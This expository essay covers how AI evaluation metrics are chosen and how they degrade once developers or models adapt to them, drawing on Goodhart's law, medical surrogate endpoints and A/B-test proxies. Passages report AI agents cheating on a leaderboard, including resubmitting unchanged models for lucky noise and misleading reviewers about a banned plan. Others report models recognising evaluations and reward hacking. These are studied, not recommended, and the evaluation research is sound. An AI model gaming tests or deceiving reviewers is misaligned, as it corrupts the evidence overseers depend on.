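# Selecting and combining evaluation metrics when the evaluated system can adapt to them

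## Metrics, indices and the ways evaluated systems adapt to them

A metric is a rule that turns an AI system's behaviour on a set of tasks into a number. Most metrics belong to a benchmark, a collection of tasks with a scoring rule, and scores from many benchmarks are used in public rankings, or leaderboards. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation*, a game-theoretic study of benchmarks, that a high leaderboard rank brings a developer market position, investment and the attention of regulators. Developers therefore have reason to care about the score itself. A metric that measured quality well in past systems may measure it badly in systems built with that metric in mind, so choosing and combining metrics is partly a matter of statistics and partly one of incentives.

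### Ten honesty tests and one score

Suppose an evaluator must publish a single honesty score for each of several dozen language models and has ten candidate tests to build it from. Honesty is the construct, the quality the evaluator wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Each test supplies a metric. The evaluator combines several metrics into the published score, which is called a composite index.

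*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark in much the same way, into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

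*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents devised training methods to make small models misbehave less. The test suites put together for the experiment contain ten real candidates for the honesty index.

| What the test looks for | Candidate tests |
|---|---|
| False statements under pressure, where the model otherwise gives the true answer | MASK, DeceptionBench |
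| Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT, SYCON-Bench |
| Claims that a supplied source does not support | RAGTruth, SummEdits |
| Confident answers to questions the model cannot answer | AbstentionBench, LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, a comparison of stated confidence with accuracy |

Chen and colleagues classify these as four different failures and call only the first deception. No statistical procedure will settle whether all four belong in an index of honesty, because that depends on the definition of honesty.

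Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed honesty tests really measure whether a model has its facts right. In their own test, they ask a model the same factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then give the model an incentive to state something false, and count a lie if its statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. An index that relies heavily on tests of factual knowledge would therefore tend to rise as models grow, whether or not they lie less.

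Agreement among the ten tests would also be weak evidence that they cover honesty as a whole, because tests can correlate with one another and all miss the same part of it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception. All 50 tested fabrication, the production of false content, but only 18% tested omission, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

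The evaluator combines the ten tests into one score in three steps. First, the evaluator screens the tests on calibration data, here past models whose honesty is already known from trusted outside evidence, and drops those that do not track honesty. Second, the evaluator uses held-out data, from models that played no part in the screening, to check that each remaining test's result changes when honesty changes (responsiveness) and otherwise stays stable (low noise). Third, the evaluator chooses a formula that merges the remaining tests into an index. All of this evidence comes from models whose developers had never seen the index.

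### Three routes of adaptation

Adaptation is any change in a system, its training or its reporting made in response to how evaluators score it, whether or not the system gets better. It can happen at submission, in training, or during the test.

Developers can choose which models and results to submit. A company with twenty versions of a model can run the honesty tests on all of them and submit the one with the luckiest scores, or report only the six of ten tests that look good. On leaderboards that rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers, a model's rank can also depend on which other models are entered. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of whichever model helped most could lift one unchanged model from 19th place to 4th, though a gain of one to seven places was more typical.

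Developers can raise a score directly by training on the benchmark's own data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models a developer who chooses which of the benchmark's datasets to train on and how intensively to train on each, with a fixed cost for every dataset. *Leaderboard Incentives* uses the industry term "benchmaxxing" for spending post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training run) on benchmark-specific gains. Developers can also raise a score indirectly, by training on similar tasks without using the test items. Truong and colleagues stress that keeping the items out of the training data does not prevent this, because a developer who knows what kind of task the evaluator will set still has a reason to neglect everything else.

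The model itself may respond to signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen without the developer planning it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that such evaluations simulate real use, so if a model recognises the simulation and acts on that, its behaviour there is poor evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. Some clues may be impossible to remove, such as very high stakes, which models rarely encounter in ordinary work.

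*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether six models internally distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, a simple classifier reading the internal activations could separate the two, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation). However, recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as before. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

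A higher score after adaptation may not reflect a better model. Gaming is adaptation that raises the score without a matching gain in the construct. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 account of how the company trains its Claude models, describes both gaming and real improvement. Training on prompts very close to a test for blackmail cut the rate of blackmail on that test but did not improve results on a separate, held-out assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how the model should act) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably improved alignment, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the gain did not generalise when their agents optimised a single benchmark. When the agents optimised three to five at once, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark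 for all ten failures in the study.

In both experiments, the score on the target test alone could not have distinguished the two outcomes. The developer's intent does not distinguish them either. A developer who sincerely improves a model on ten narrow tasks but neglects the rest of honesty has made a real gain on those tasks, but if the index is meant to measure honesty as a whole, the score has still risen more than overall honesty has.

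### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists described the problem long before anyone ranked language models. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in 1997 and took the idea from Keith Hoskin.

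Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist, was probably the first to describe this problem, since versions of Campbell's law date to 1969. The law holds that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's example was the school achievement test. Under ordinary teaching, test scores are a fair sign of what pupils have learned, but once they become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too.

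Goodhart's wording implies that the honesty index may stop tracking honesty. Campbell's law implies that pursuing the index may also cause harm itself, for instance by drawing safety researchers away from kinds of deception that none of the ten tests cover.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the names Goodhart and Campbell for a narrower distinction. In its "Goodhart regime", an agent shifts effort from what the evaluator does not check to what it does, and a broader evaluation helps. In its "Campbell regime", a capable agent produces outputs that are harder to assess, so the evaluation gets worse, possibly faster than anyone can repair it. The paper presents the Campbell regime as a conjecture.

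### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Neither law explains why the relationship breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. It uses *G* for the true goal and *M* for the metric, and considers a regulator who accepts only cases where *M* exceeds a threshold. In the running case, *G* is a model's honesty, *M* is its score, and the regulator is whoever uses the score to choose or improve models.

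**Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus noise:

*M* = *G* + noise

A model with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, and probably also had good luck. If both terms follow independent normal distributions, and *M* and *G* are measured from their averages, the expected honesty of a model with score *M* is

*M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(noise))

When noise varies as much as honesty does, a model that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points above average in honesty. Chen and colleagues warn that their headline result is biased upwards in this way, because the winning method was the best of roughly 150, each with a noisy score. Using more test items shrinks the effect, but Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric. The same effect applies when evaluators choose between tests, since the candidate that looks best on past models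 probably also benefited from luck.

**Extremal Goodhart** can occur when strong selection on a metric leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the metric's link to the goal. The evaluator may have fitted too simple a relationship to a narrow range of data, or the relationship itself may change at the extreme.

MASK shows how the second could happen. Its honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasions do not count as lies. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lying rate among the ten models in the main list, 26.6%, for an honesty score of about 73. But no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 of those 73 points came from evasion, refusal or the lack of a consistent belief. Among these ten models, a lower lying rate may still be a decent sign of honesty. However, strong enough selection on the score among thousands of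 training runs could favor a model that never commits itself to anything, because such a model would score 100.

In the **causal** case, someone intervenes to raise the metric, and the intervention breaks the metric's link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Two tests that used to agree will then probably agree less.

Suppose a language model normally uses phrases like "I may be wrong" where it is in fact likely to be wrong, so that counting them works as a rough honesty metric. If a developer then trains the model to use such phrases, the count goes up, but the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, which made the phrases informative, need not change. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes this combination of modest language and poor calibration. Unlike the extremal case, this failure can occur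 even when the developer was right about how the metric and the goal used to be related, because the training itself changes that relationship.

In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals acts on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed the snakes.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents worked to climb a leaderboard, and monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise would raise its score, deliberately exploiting the regressional effect. In ten, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan (some attempts did more than one). Resubmission was the only form of cheating that succeeded,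 and only when the noise happened to be favorable.

An evaluator who finds that the index has drifted away from honesty cannot conclude that someone cheated. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, which happens whenever somebody picks the models with the highest scores. Causal effects don't require any intent to game the metric either, because a well-meant intervention breaks the link between metric and goal as thoroughly as a cynical one. Only the adversarial mechanism needs a second party with different goals, and even that does not require much bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra cases cover any agent whose goals an incentive has pulled towards the metric, which would include a research team that wants an honest model but whose budget depends on the leaderboard.

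### Four views of what to do

In one long-standing view, described by Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, the index is a measuring instrument, a good test item is a precise and valid signal of an underlying ability, and the evaluator's job is to find more such items. Haupt and colleagues instead adapt an economic model of incentives across several tasks. They would set each item's weight by the effort it induces, which depends on the item's value to society, how hard it is to improve on and how noisy it is. Truong and colleagues would conceal which tasks will count, so that a developer who cannot predict the test does best by training broadly. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) keeps the scores separate and requires a system to pass on each dimension, so that high accuracy cannot make up for weak control.

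## Screening candidate metrics against past outcomes

Evaluators who treat an index as a measuring instrument choose metrics that, in past cases, tracked an outcome they trust but cannot practically measure every time. Medical researchers have long substituted quick measurements for slow outcomes, and online companies have since worked out much of the statistics for doing this.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

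A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Trials that use one can be smaller and finish years earlier. More than half of drug approvals in the United States and Europe now rest on surrogates, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025).

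Drugs for irregular heartbeats are a classic example of a surrogate measure failing. People with ventricular arrhythmia have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications, so doctors expected that suppressing it after a heart attack would save lives. Three drugs suppressed it, and American regulators approved them for severe cases before anyone had checked their effect on deaths. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that a randomised trial then found 63 deaths among patients on two of the drugs and 26 in the matching placebo group. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a situation in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though better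 surrogate values normally go with better outcomes.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had set out when a surrogate can safely replace the outcome. The aim, as *Informed decision‐making* explains, is that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. For this, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. If *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment a patient received, the second requirement is

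P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient had should not help us predict the outcome. The arrhythmia drugs evidently violated this condition, since they affected survival in some way that was not visible in the heartbeat.

Researchers can usually check the first requirement easily, but the second is much harder. Fleming and DeMets describe several ways a surrogate can fail it. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that does not help cause the outcome. The disease may harm patients by several routes, and the treatment may affect only the route that runs through the surrogate, or only the others. The treatment may also have effects unrelated to the disease, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important case. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*,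 a set of reporting guidelines, therefore describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome even when the two correlate perfectly inside each group of a trial. Suppose that harm equals the surrogate value in the untreated group and twice that value in the treated group. If the treatment lowers the average surrogate value from 10 to 7, average harm rises from 10 to 14. A similar result is plausible whenever a surrogate counts mild and serious cases together. In a trial of the drug finasteride, fewer treated men developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of them had high-grade cancers, which are more likely to kill.

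An honesty test could fail in the same way. If it gives crude and subtle lies equal weight but detects crude ones more easily, training may remove mostly crude lies. The number of lies counted would fall, but the remaining lies would be more harmful on average.

Medical agencies therefore look for a different kind of evidence. Taylor and colleagues describe a framework with three levels. The lowest is a plausible biological explanation, the next is a correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients, and the highest is a correlation between treatment *effects* across randomised trials, where treatments that moved the surrogate more also moved the outcome more. Kidney function meets this highest standard unusually well, partly because a patient cannot reach kidney failure without losing kidney function. Across 66 trials, a treatment's effect on the rate of kidney function decline explained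 97% of the variation in its effect on kidney failure and similar outcomes.

Even so, a surrogate that predicts outcomes well for one kind of treatment may not do so for another. LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins, but it seems to predict them less well with fibrates, another class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. In this framework, evidence from a different class of treatment may not qualify for the highest level. Practice is also less strict than the framework. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* found that, in a selection of cancer-drug appraisals by NICE, the British agency that assesses treatments, the documents gave a measure of association for only 6 of 37 surrogates.

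For AI metrics, a correlation across fifty released models is evidence of the middle kind, with each model corresponding to a patient. The highest kind would require many separate changes in training, with both the metric and the trusted outcome measured before and after each one. The difference matters because accuracy and dishonesty can both rise with the computing power used in training, as in the MASK results. A correlation that arises this way is little help in predicting what happens when a developer trains on something resembling the test.

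### Sensitivity, directionality and proxy quality

Online companies have records of many separate changes they have tested in A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with users who do not see it. The company usually cares most about a slow outcome, such as long-term profit or retention, called the north star metric. A test of a week or two rarely moves this metric detectably, so teams decide by a faster proxy metric. They can use old experiments to check which proxies would have led to good decisions.

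*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Microsoft screened candidate metrics for its search engine, Bing. Experts labelled each past experiment as good or bad for users. They drew on user studies and feedback as well as existing metrics, because labels based only on existing metrics would have favoured those metrics over new ones. Analysts then counted how often a candidate metric moved significantly in the direction the label implied.

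Some intuitive metrics agreed poorly with the labels. Sessions per user, a common measure of a site's success, had the lowest agreement of the metrics compared, mainly because experiments hardly ever changed it. Queries per user agreed better when a decrease counted as an improvement, since people who find what they want do not have to search again. A small change in definition could also matter a lot. One metric recorded the time until a user first clicked on a result. Its agreement with the labels tripled when analysts counted only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds.

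Bing's count combines two properties that later work separates. Sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which a metric moved by a statistically significant amount. Directionality is the extent to which it moved the same way as the north star. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) take both properties from earlier work, including a 2016 paper by Deng and Shi. They measure directionality as the correlation, across experiments, between a metric's short-term change and the north star's long-term change. In more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, they found that metrics with more of one property tended to have less of the other. Of 70 metrics, the north star's own short-term value had the highest correlation with its long-term value and the lowest sensitivity.

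An evaluator who has to pick one metric needs some rate of exchange between the two. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, derive one by asking how well the *measured* effect on the proxy will correlate with the *true* effect on the north star. Write Δ*N* for a change's true effect on the north star and Δ*P* for its true effect on the proxy. Then

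proxy quality = corr(Δ*N*, Δ*P*) / √(1 + noise variance / Var(Δ*P*))

The numerator shows how well the proxy would track the north star if both were measured without error. The denominator penalises proxies whose noise is large compared with their true effects. Dividing by it is the same as multiplying by the square root of the proxy's reliability, which is the share of its observed variance that comes from true effects.

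The best proxy depends on the size of the test because noise shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the true effects on metric A have a correlation of 0.8 with those on the north star, but metric A's noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects. For metric B, the correlation is only 0.4, but the noise variance is 0.44 times the variance of the true effects.

| | Quality in a small test | Quality with ten times the sample |
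|---|---|---|
| Metric A (closely aligned, noisy) | 0.8 / √9 = 0.27 | 0.8 / √1.8 = 0.60 |
| Metric B (loosely aligned, steady) | 0.4 / √1.44 = 0.33 | 0.4 / √1.044 = 0.39 |

The same could happen with honesty tests. The steady but loosely related metric might be better for a short quiz, while an evaluator who can use thousands of items should prefer the closely related one.

In Tripuraneni and colleagues' data from 307 A/B tests, one candidate metric agreed well with the north star metric's results but moved significantly in only 6% of experiments. Another agreed much less well but moved significantly in 37%, and it had the higher proxy quality, 0.26 against 0.17. A weighted combination of the candidates had a higher proxy quality than either, at 0.30.

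### Provenzano's test of proxy rankings

The formula needs the correlation between true effects, which nobody observes. The obvious substitute is the correlation between measured effects, but that has a known flaw. A company normally measures the proxy and the north star on the same customers. If chance puts a few more enthusiastic shoppers in the group that sees a new feature, clicks and profit both look better, and the two metrics seem to move together even if the feature did nothing. In terms of covariance (how much two quantities vary together),

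observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Researchers at Netflix, Google and Booking have developed methods that remove the second term, which gives a better estimate of the first. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) tested whether this also leads to a better choice of proxy, using an archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies (14 single metrics and 55 composites). The north star was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. By the central estimate, only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects was real, and the rest was noise.

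To find out which candidates really tracked profit, Provenzano randomly split the customers in each experiment into two halves. The candidate's effect was estimated from one half and the effect on profit from the other, so that a lucky draw of customers could not raise both. The better a candidate tracked profit by this test, the more strongly its sampling error tended to correlate with profit's (the rank correlation between the two was 0.65). This is because the correlation between sampling errors largely reflects how the two metrics correlate among individual customers, which in this archive happened to be a useful hint about how their true effects correlated.

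Subtracting the shared error can then make a ranking worse, even when the analyst knows that error exactly. Provenzano gives an example with two candidates, where A is truly better.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With unlimited data, both methods put A first. But the analyst has to estimate the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments. Subtracting an exactly known quantity cuts the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing the uncertainty of that estimate. If the estimated gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.4, the uncorrected method picks the wrong candidate about 2% of the time and the corrected method about 31%. To match the uncorrected method's accuracy, the corrected method would need an error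 four times smaller, which takes sixteen times as many experiments.

Provenzano then ran a simulation that had the archive's measured characteristics and a known correct ranking of the candidates. Pair accuracy is the probability that a method puts two candidates in the correct order.

| What the method does with the shared error | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keeps it, and corrects for the proxy's own noise | 0.854 |
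| Keeps it, with no correction at all | 0.817 |
| Removes part of it | 0.788 |
| Removes all of it | 0.730 |
| Removes all of it, then rescales the result | 0.643 |

Every method in the simulation received the exact error covariances, so bad estimates of them cannot explain the losses. When Provenzano rebuilt the simulation without shared error, the uncorrected method dropped to 0.602 and fell behind all but one of the corrections. Perhaps the most telling result came from another method, which estimated the true-effect correlations with almost no bias. It ordered pairs correctly 72% of the time, against 82% for the biased baseline, and found about a third of the true top five candidates, while the baseline found two thirds. Noise that differs between candidates harms a ranking, but a bias that affects them all equally does not.

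The study also tested the methods on real experiments that had not been used in the ranking. For each candidate metric, a product change counted as shipped if the metric moved significantly, and the candidate's payoff was the average effect of its shipped changes on profit. Provenzano defines a method's reward as the rank correlation between its scores for the candidates and their payoffs. The uncorrected method's reward was 0.249 when the shipping decisions and payoffs came from different customers, and 0.562 when they came from the same customers. The second figure was higher only because the same chance variation that triggered a decision to ship also inflated the profit credited to it. In a check where every true effect was zero, using the same customers for both still produced a positive expected payoff for all 69 candidates, while using different customers produced almost none.

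On separate customers, the methods ranked in nearly the order that the simulation had predicted (a rank correlation of 0.93 between the predicted and actual gaps), though no single gap was statistically significant. A few experiments dominate the fits, so for the typical candidate metric the archive of 262 experiments is equivalent to only about ten. The archive also comes from a single platform, and results were mixed when Provenzano ranked candidates in one product area and scored them in another. With more experiments and a better-measured north-star metric, the corrections should perform best.

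The finding that shared error was informative may well not carry over to evaluating AI systems, because it depends on the archive. The inflated reward is a more general problem. If human judges rate the same responses that an automated metric scored, an unusually poor batch will lower both numbers, and the metric will seem to track human judgement better than it does. An evaluator can avoid this by computing the metric on one set of responses and collecting human ratings on another.

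### Screening AI metrics against human judgement

Human judgement is a common trusted outcome for language models. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a system that draws on a bank of existing metrics, generates new ones, and checks the results against human feedback such as rating scales and thumbs up or down. It was tested on some tasks, such as simplifying text, for which the bank already held metrics designed by researchers. For the other tasks the bank held none, so success depended on how well existing metrics transferred and how good the generated ones were. These tasks matter more to an evaluator with a new construct, who will rarely find a ready-made metric for it. The study aimed to show closer agreement with human judgement than competing methods achieve.

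Agreement on individual responses does not guarantee that a metric will rank whole models correctly, and there is much less data on rankings. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compared standard benchmarks with human preferences between chatbot answers to find out which cheap benchmarks could predict the results of expensive human evaluation. The human evaluation was large, but it covered only four models, all from Meta's Llama 2 Chat family. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a benchmark unrelated to human preferences has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them exactly as people do. Among a hundred such benchmarks, about four would match the human ranking by chance.

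### Many metrics and few models

The trouble is general and gets worse as candidates become cheaper to produce. Suppose an evaluator has 20 metrics that are all worthless and independent of one another, and keeps any that passes a significance test at the 5% level. Each has a 95% chance of failing, as it should. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An evaluator who screens many metrics will probably find one that appears to predict the trusted outcome, even if none of them do. The best of 20 worthless metrics will typically show a correlation of about 0.6 with that outcome when screened on ten models, and about 0.35 when screened on thirty. Generating metrics automatically makes it easy to try 2,000 instead of 20, which raises the highest correlation expected by chance.

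Real candidate metrics usually overlap, which makes a false pass somewhat less likely than 64%. Overlapping metrics also tend to pass together, so three that agree may look like confirmation when they all reflect the same chance result. Models overlap too. Several versions from one developer share data and training methods, so fifty models may provide much less information than fifty independent cases would, as happened with Provenzano's 262 experiments.

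The standard remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each must then pass at 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false pass back to about 5%. With few models, though, this threshold may be impossible to meet. If the evaluator tests only whether a metric ranks the models in the right order, even a perfect ranking of four models would occur by chance 4.2% of the time, so it cannot pass. Any metric needs at least six models to pass, and a good but imperfect one needs many more.

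Selection can also go uncounted when it happens before the formal screening. Twenty of Provenzano's 69 candidates came from a search through 2,497 combinations of metrics, which partly used the observed correlation in overlapping data. Provenzano discloses this and repeats the main results without those twenty. On the remaining 49 candidates, the reward for the uncorrected correlation, which had helped select the twenty, fell from 0.249 to 0.191. An evaluator who tries thirty prompts for an automated judge and reports the best one has made a similar selection, and should count all thirty as candidates.

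### Calibration data and later adaptation

These precautions all address errors in interpreting past data. The main objection to screening is that the calibration data come from a time when no developer had a reason to raise the chosen metric. Training aimed at the index is like a new class of medical treatment, and the metric has been checked only on older classes.

The statistical methods assume that new cases will resemble old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues treat the true effects in past and future experiments as draws from one distribution, and they warn that their procedure may work poorly where conditions change a lot. Dmitriev and Wu illustrate the risk with a metric that counts a search as successful if the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. This works in many situations but misses searches that the results page answers by itself, such as a question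 about the time in Rome. If the company made the metric a goal, a team that added a helpful instant answer would lower its own score.

Defenders of precise measurement can reply that evaluators should recalibrate by continuing to measure the trusted outcome on a sample of new models, comparing it with the metric, and adjusting or dropping the metric when the two diverge. Bing's analysts did something somewhat similar when they deliberately added experiments in which the current metrics had failed to their collection, so that candidate replacements would be tested on the hard cases. Defenders can also point to kidney function and look for metrics so closely tied to the construct that a developer can hardly change one without changing the other. A test of whether a program runs correctly on varied real tasks comes closer to this than a count of cautious phrases used to measure honesty.

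Recalibration works best when adaptation changes every developer's score by the same amount. If each developer's training adds ten points to the honesty score without changing how honest its system is, the ranking stays right and the evaluator can subtract the ten points. If one developer gains twenty points this way and another gains none, no single adjustment will correct the ranking. The evaluator then has to measure the trusted outcome for each developer separately, so the metric no longer saves much work.

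The number of available models also limits screening. Suppose the correlation between a metric and honesty drops sharply, from 0.8 to 0.5, after the index is published. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% level, an evaluator would need about 55 independent models from before publication and another 55 from after it, each with a trusted measurement of honesty. Few evaluators have that many. Trusted measurements are also expensive (Dmitriev and Wu call their own labelling slow and expensive), and developers can target them too. If the trusted outcome is the approval of human judges, for example, developers can train for approval, and the metric and the outcome may then still agree while both become worse measures of honesty.

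Recalibration also can't begin until developers have adapted to the metric and somebody has measured the result. By then people have already relied on the scores, just as patients relied on the arrhythmia drugs before researchers counted the deaths in the trial. If an evaluator then replaces the failed metric, they will have chosen the new one using data from before developers had any reason to optimize for it.

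## Testing responsiveness and noise on held-out models

After screening, the evaluator uses held-out data to measure the responsiveness and noise of the remaining honesty tests.

### What to hold out

Different held-out data can expose different errors.

| Held out | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Items | The result depends on the particular questions in the test |
| Models | The metric matched the calibration models by chance |
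| Every model from one developer | The match came from data and methods that one developer's models share |
| Models released later | The match has weakened as models changed |

Later models only show how the index performs under adaptation if their developers knew about it.

A random split of models is easy to make but is a weak test of how well results carry over to new kinds of model. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 80% of 213 models from a public leaderboard to estimate how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, then tested the results on the other 20%. In the best case, 2.5% of the questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro were enough to predict a model's full score with an average error of 1.2%. But a random split can put closely related models on both sides, so the error could well be larger for an unfamiliar model.

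Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to complete more of the harmful tasks they were given (a rank correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores). This apparent trade-off did not appear with 18 models, where the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39, so even 18 models can't establish that the two scores are unrelated.

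### The signal-to-noise ratio

Developers have a similar problem when they choose training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they train small models and hope that the best dataset at small scale is also the best at large scale. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, investigated which benchmarks are reliable guides for this. For a set of models trained with similar amounts of computing power, they define

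signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

They measure noise on a single model, using its last few checkpoints (copies that the developer saves during training):

noise = standard deviation of the checkpoints' scores / average of those scores

A model's last checkpoints give an estimate of the noise in the signal-to-noise ratio. They should be almost equally good, so differences between their scores are mostly noise. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across their final 30 checkpoints.

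Suppose models average 45 points on each of two benchmarks and their scores span 10 points on both. The signal is 10/45, or 0.22, on both. If the checkpoints of a typical model have a standard deviation of 1 point on benchmark A and 4 points on benchmark B, the noise is 1/45 and 4/45, and the signal-to-noise ratios are 10 and 2.5. When two models are truly 3 points apart and the noise is normally distributed, one comparison ranks them correctly about 98% of the time on A and 70% of the time on B.

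Heineman and colleagues evaluated 465 models, including models of several sizes trained on 25 datasets, on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs for which the same dataset produces the better model at a small size and at one billion parameters. The signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks (R² = 0.626), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

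Developers also fit curves called scaling laws to the results of small models to predict a large model's score. Benchmarks on which the 13-billion-parameter target model had noisier scores also had larger prediction errors (R² = 0.426, with noise measured over 30 checkpoints). *Signal and Noise*, the research institute Ai2's own summary, measures noise over 50 checkpoints and gives an R² of 0.471.

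Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of improving a benchmark:

- **Filtering subtasks.** MMLU, a broad knowledge test, averages 57 subjects. Keeping only the 16 with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Keeping six subtasks of AutoBencher, a machine-generated benchmark, raised it by 5 points.
- **Averaging checkpoints.** Scoring each model by the average of its final checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. It also reduced scaling-law error on 20 of the 30 tasks.
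- **Changing the metric.** Bits-per-byte measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers. This improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and scaling-law error on 73%.

Changing the metric had the largest effects, because small models solve so few hard problems that accuracy barely separates them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva MATH, the dataset that was better for small models was also better for large ones in 51% of pairs when models were scored by accuracy, which is about chance, and in 90% when they were scored by bits-per-byte. On the reading test SQuAD, however, switching to bits-per-byte raised scaling-law error from 7.6% to 27.8%. Bits-per-byte may also measure something slightly different from accuracy, since a model can assign high probability to a correct answer without being able to produce it.

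Filtering can also change what a test measures. If an evaluator drops the noisiest parts of an honesty test, the test may no longer cover some kinds of dishonesty. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio can reveal bad questions. They looked at 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence.

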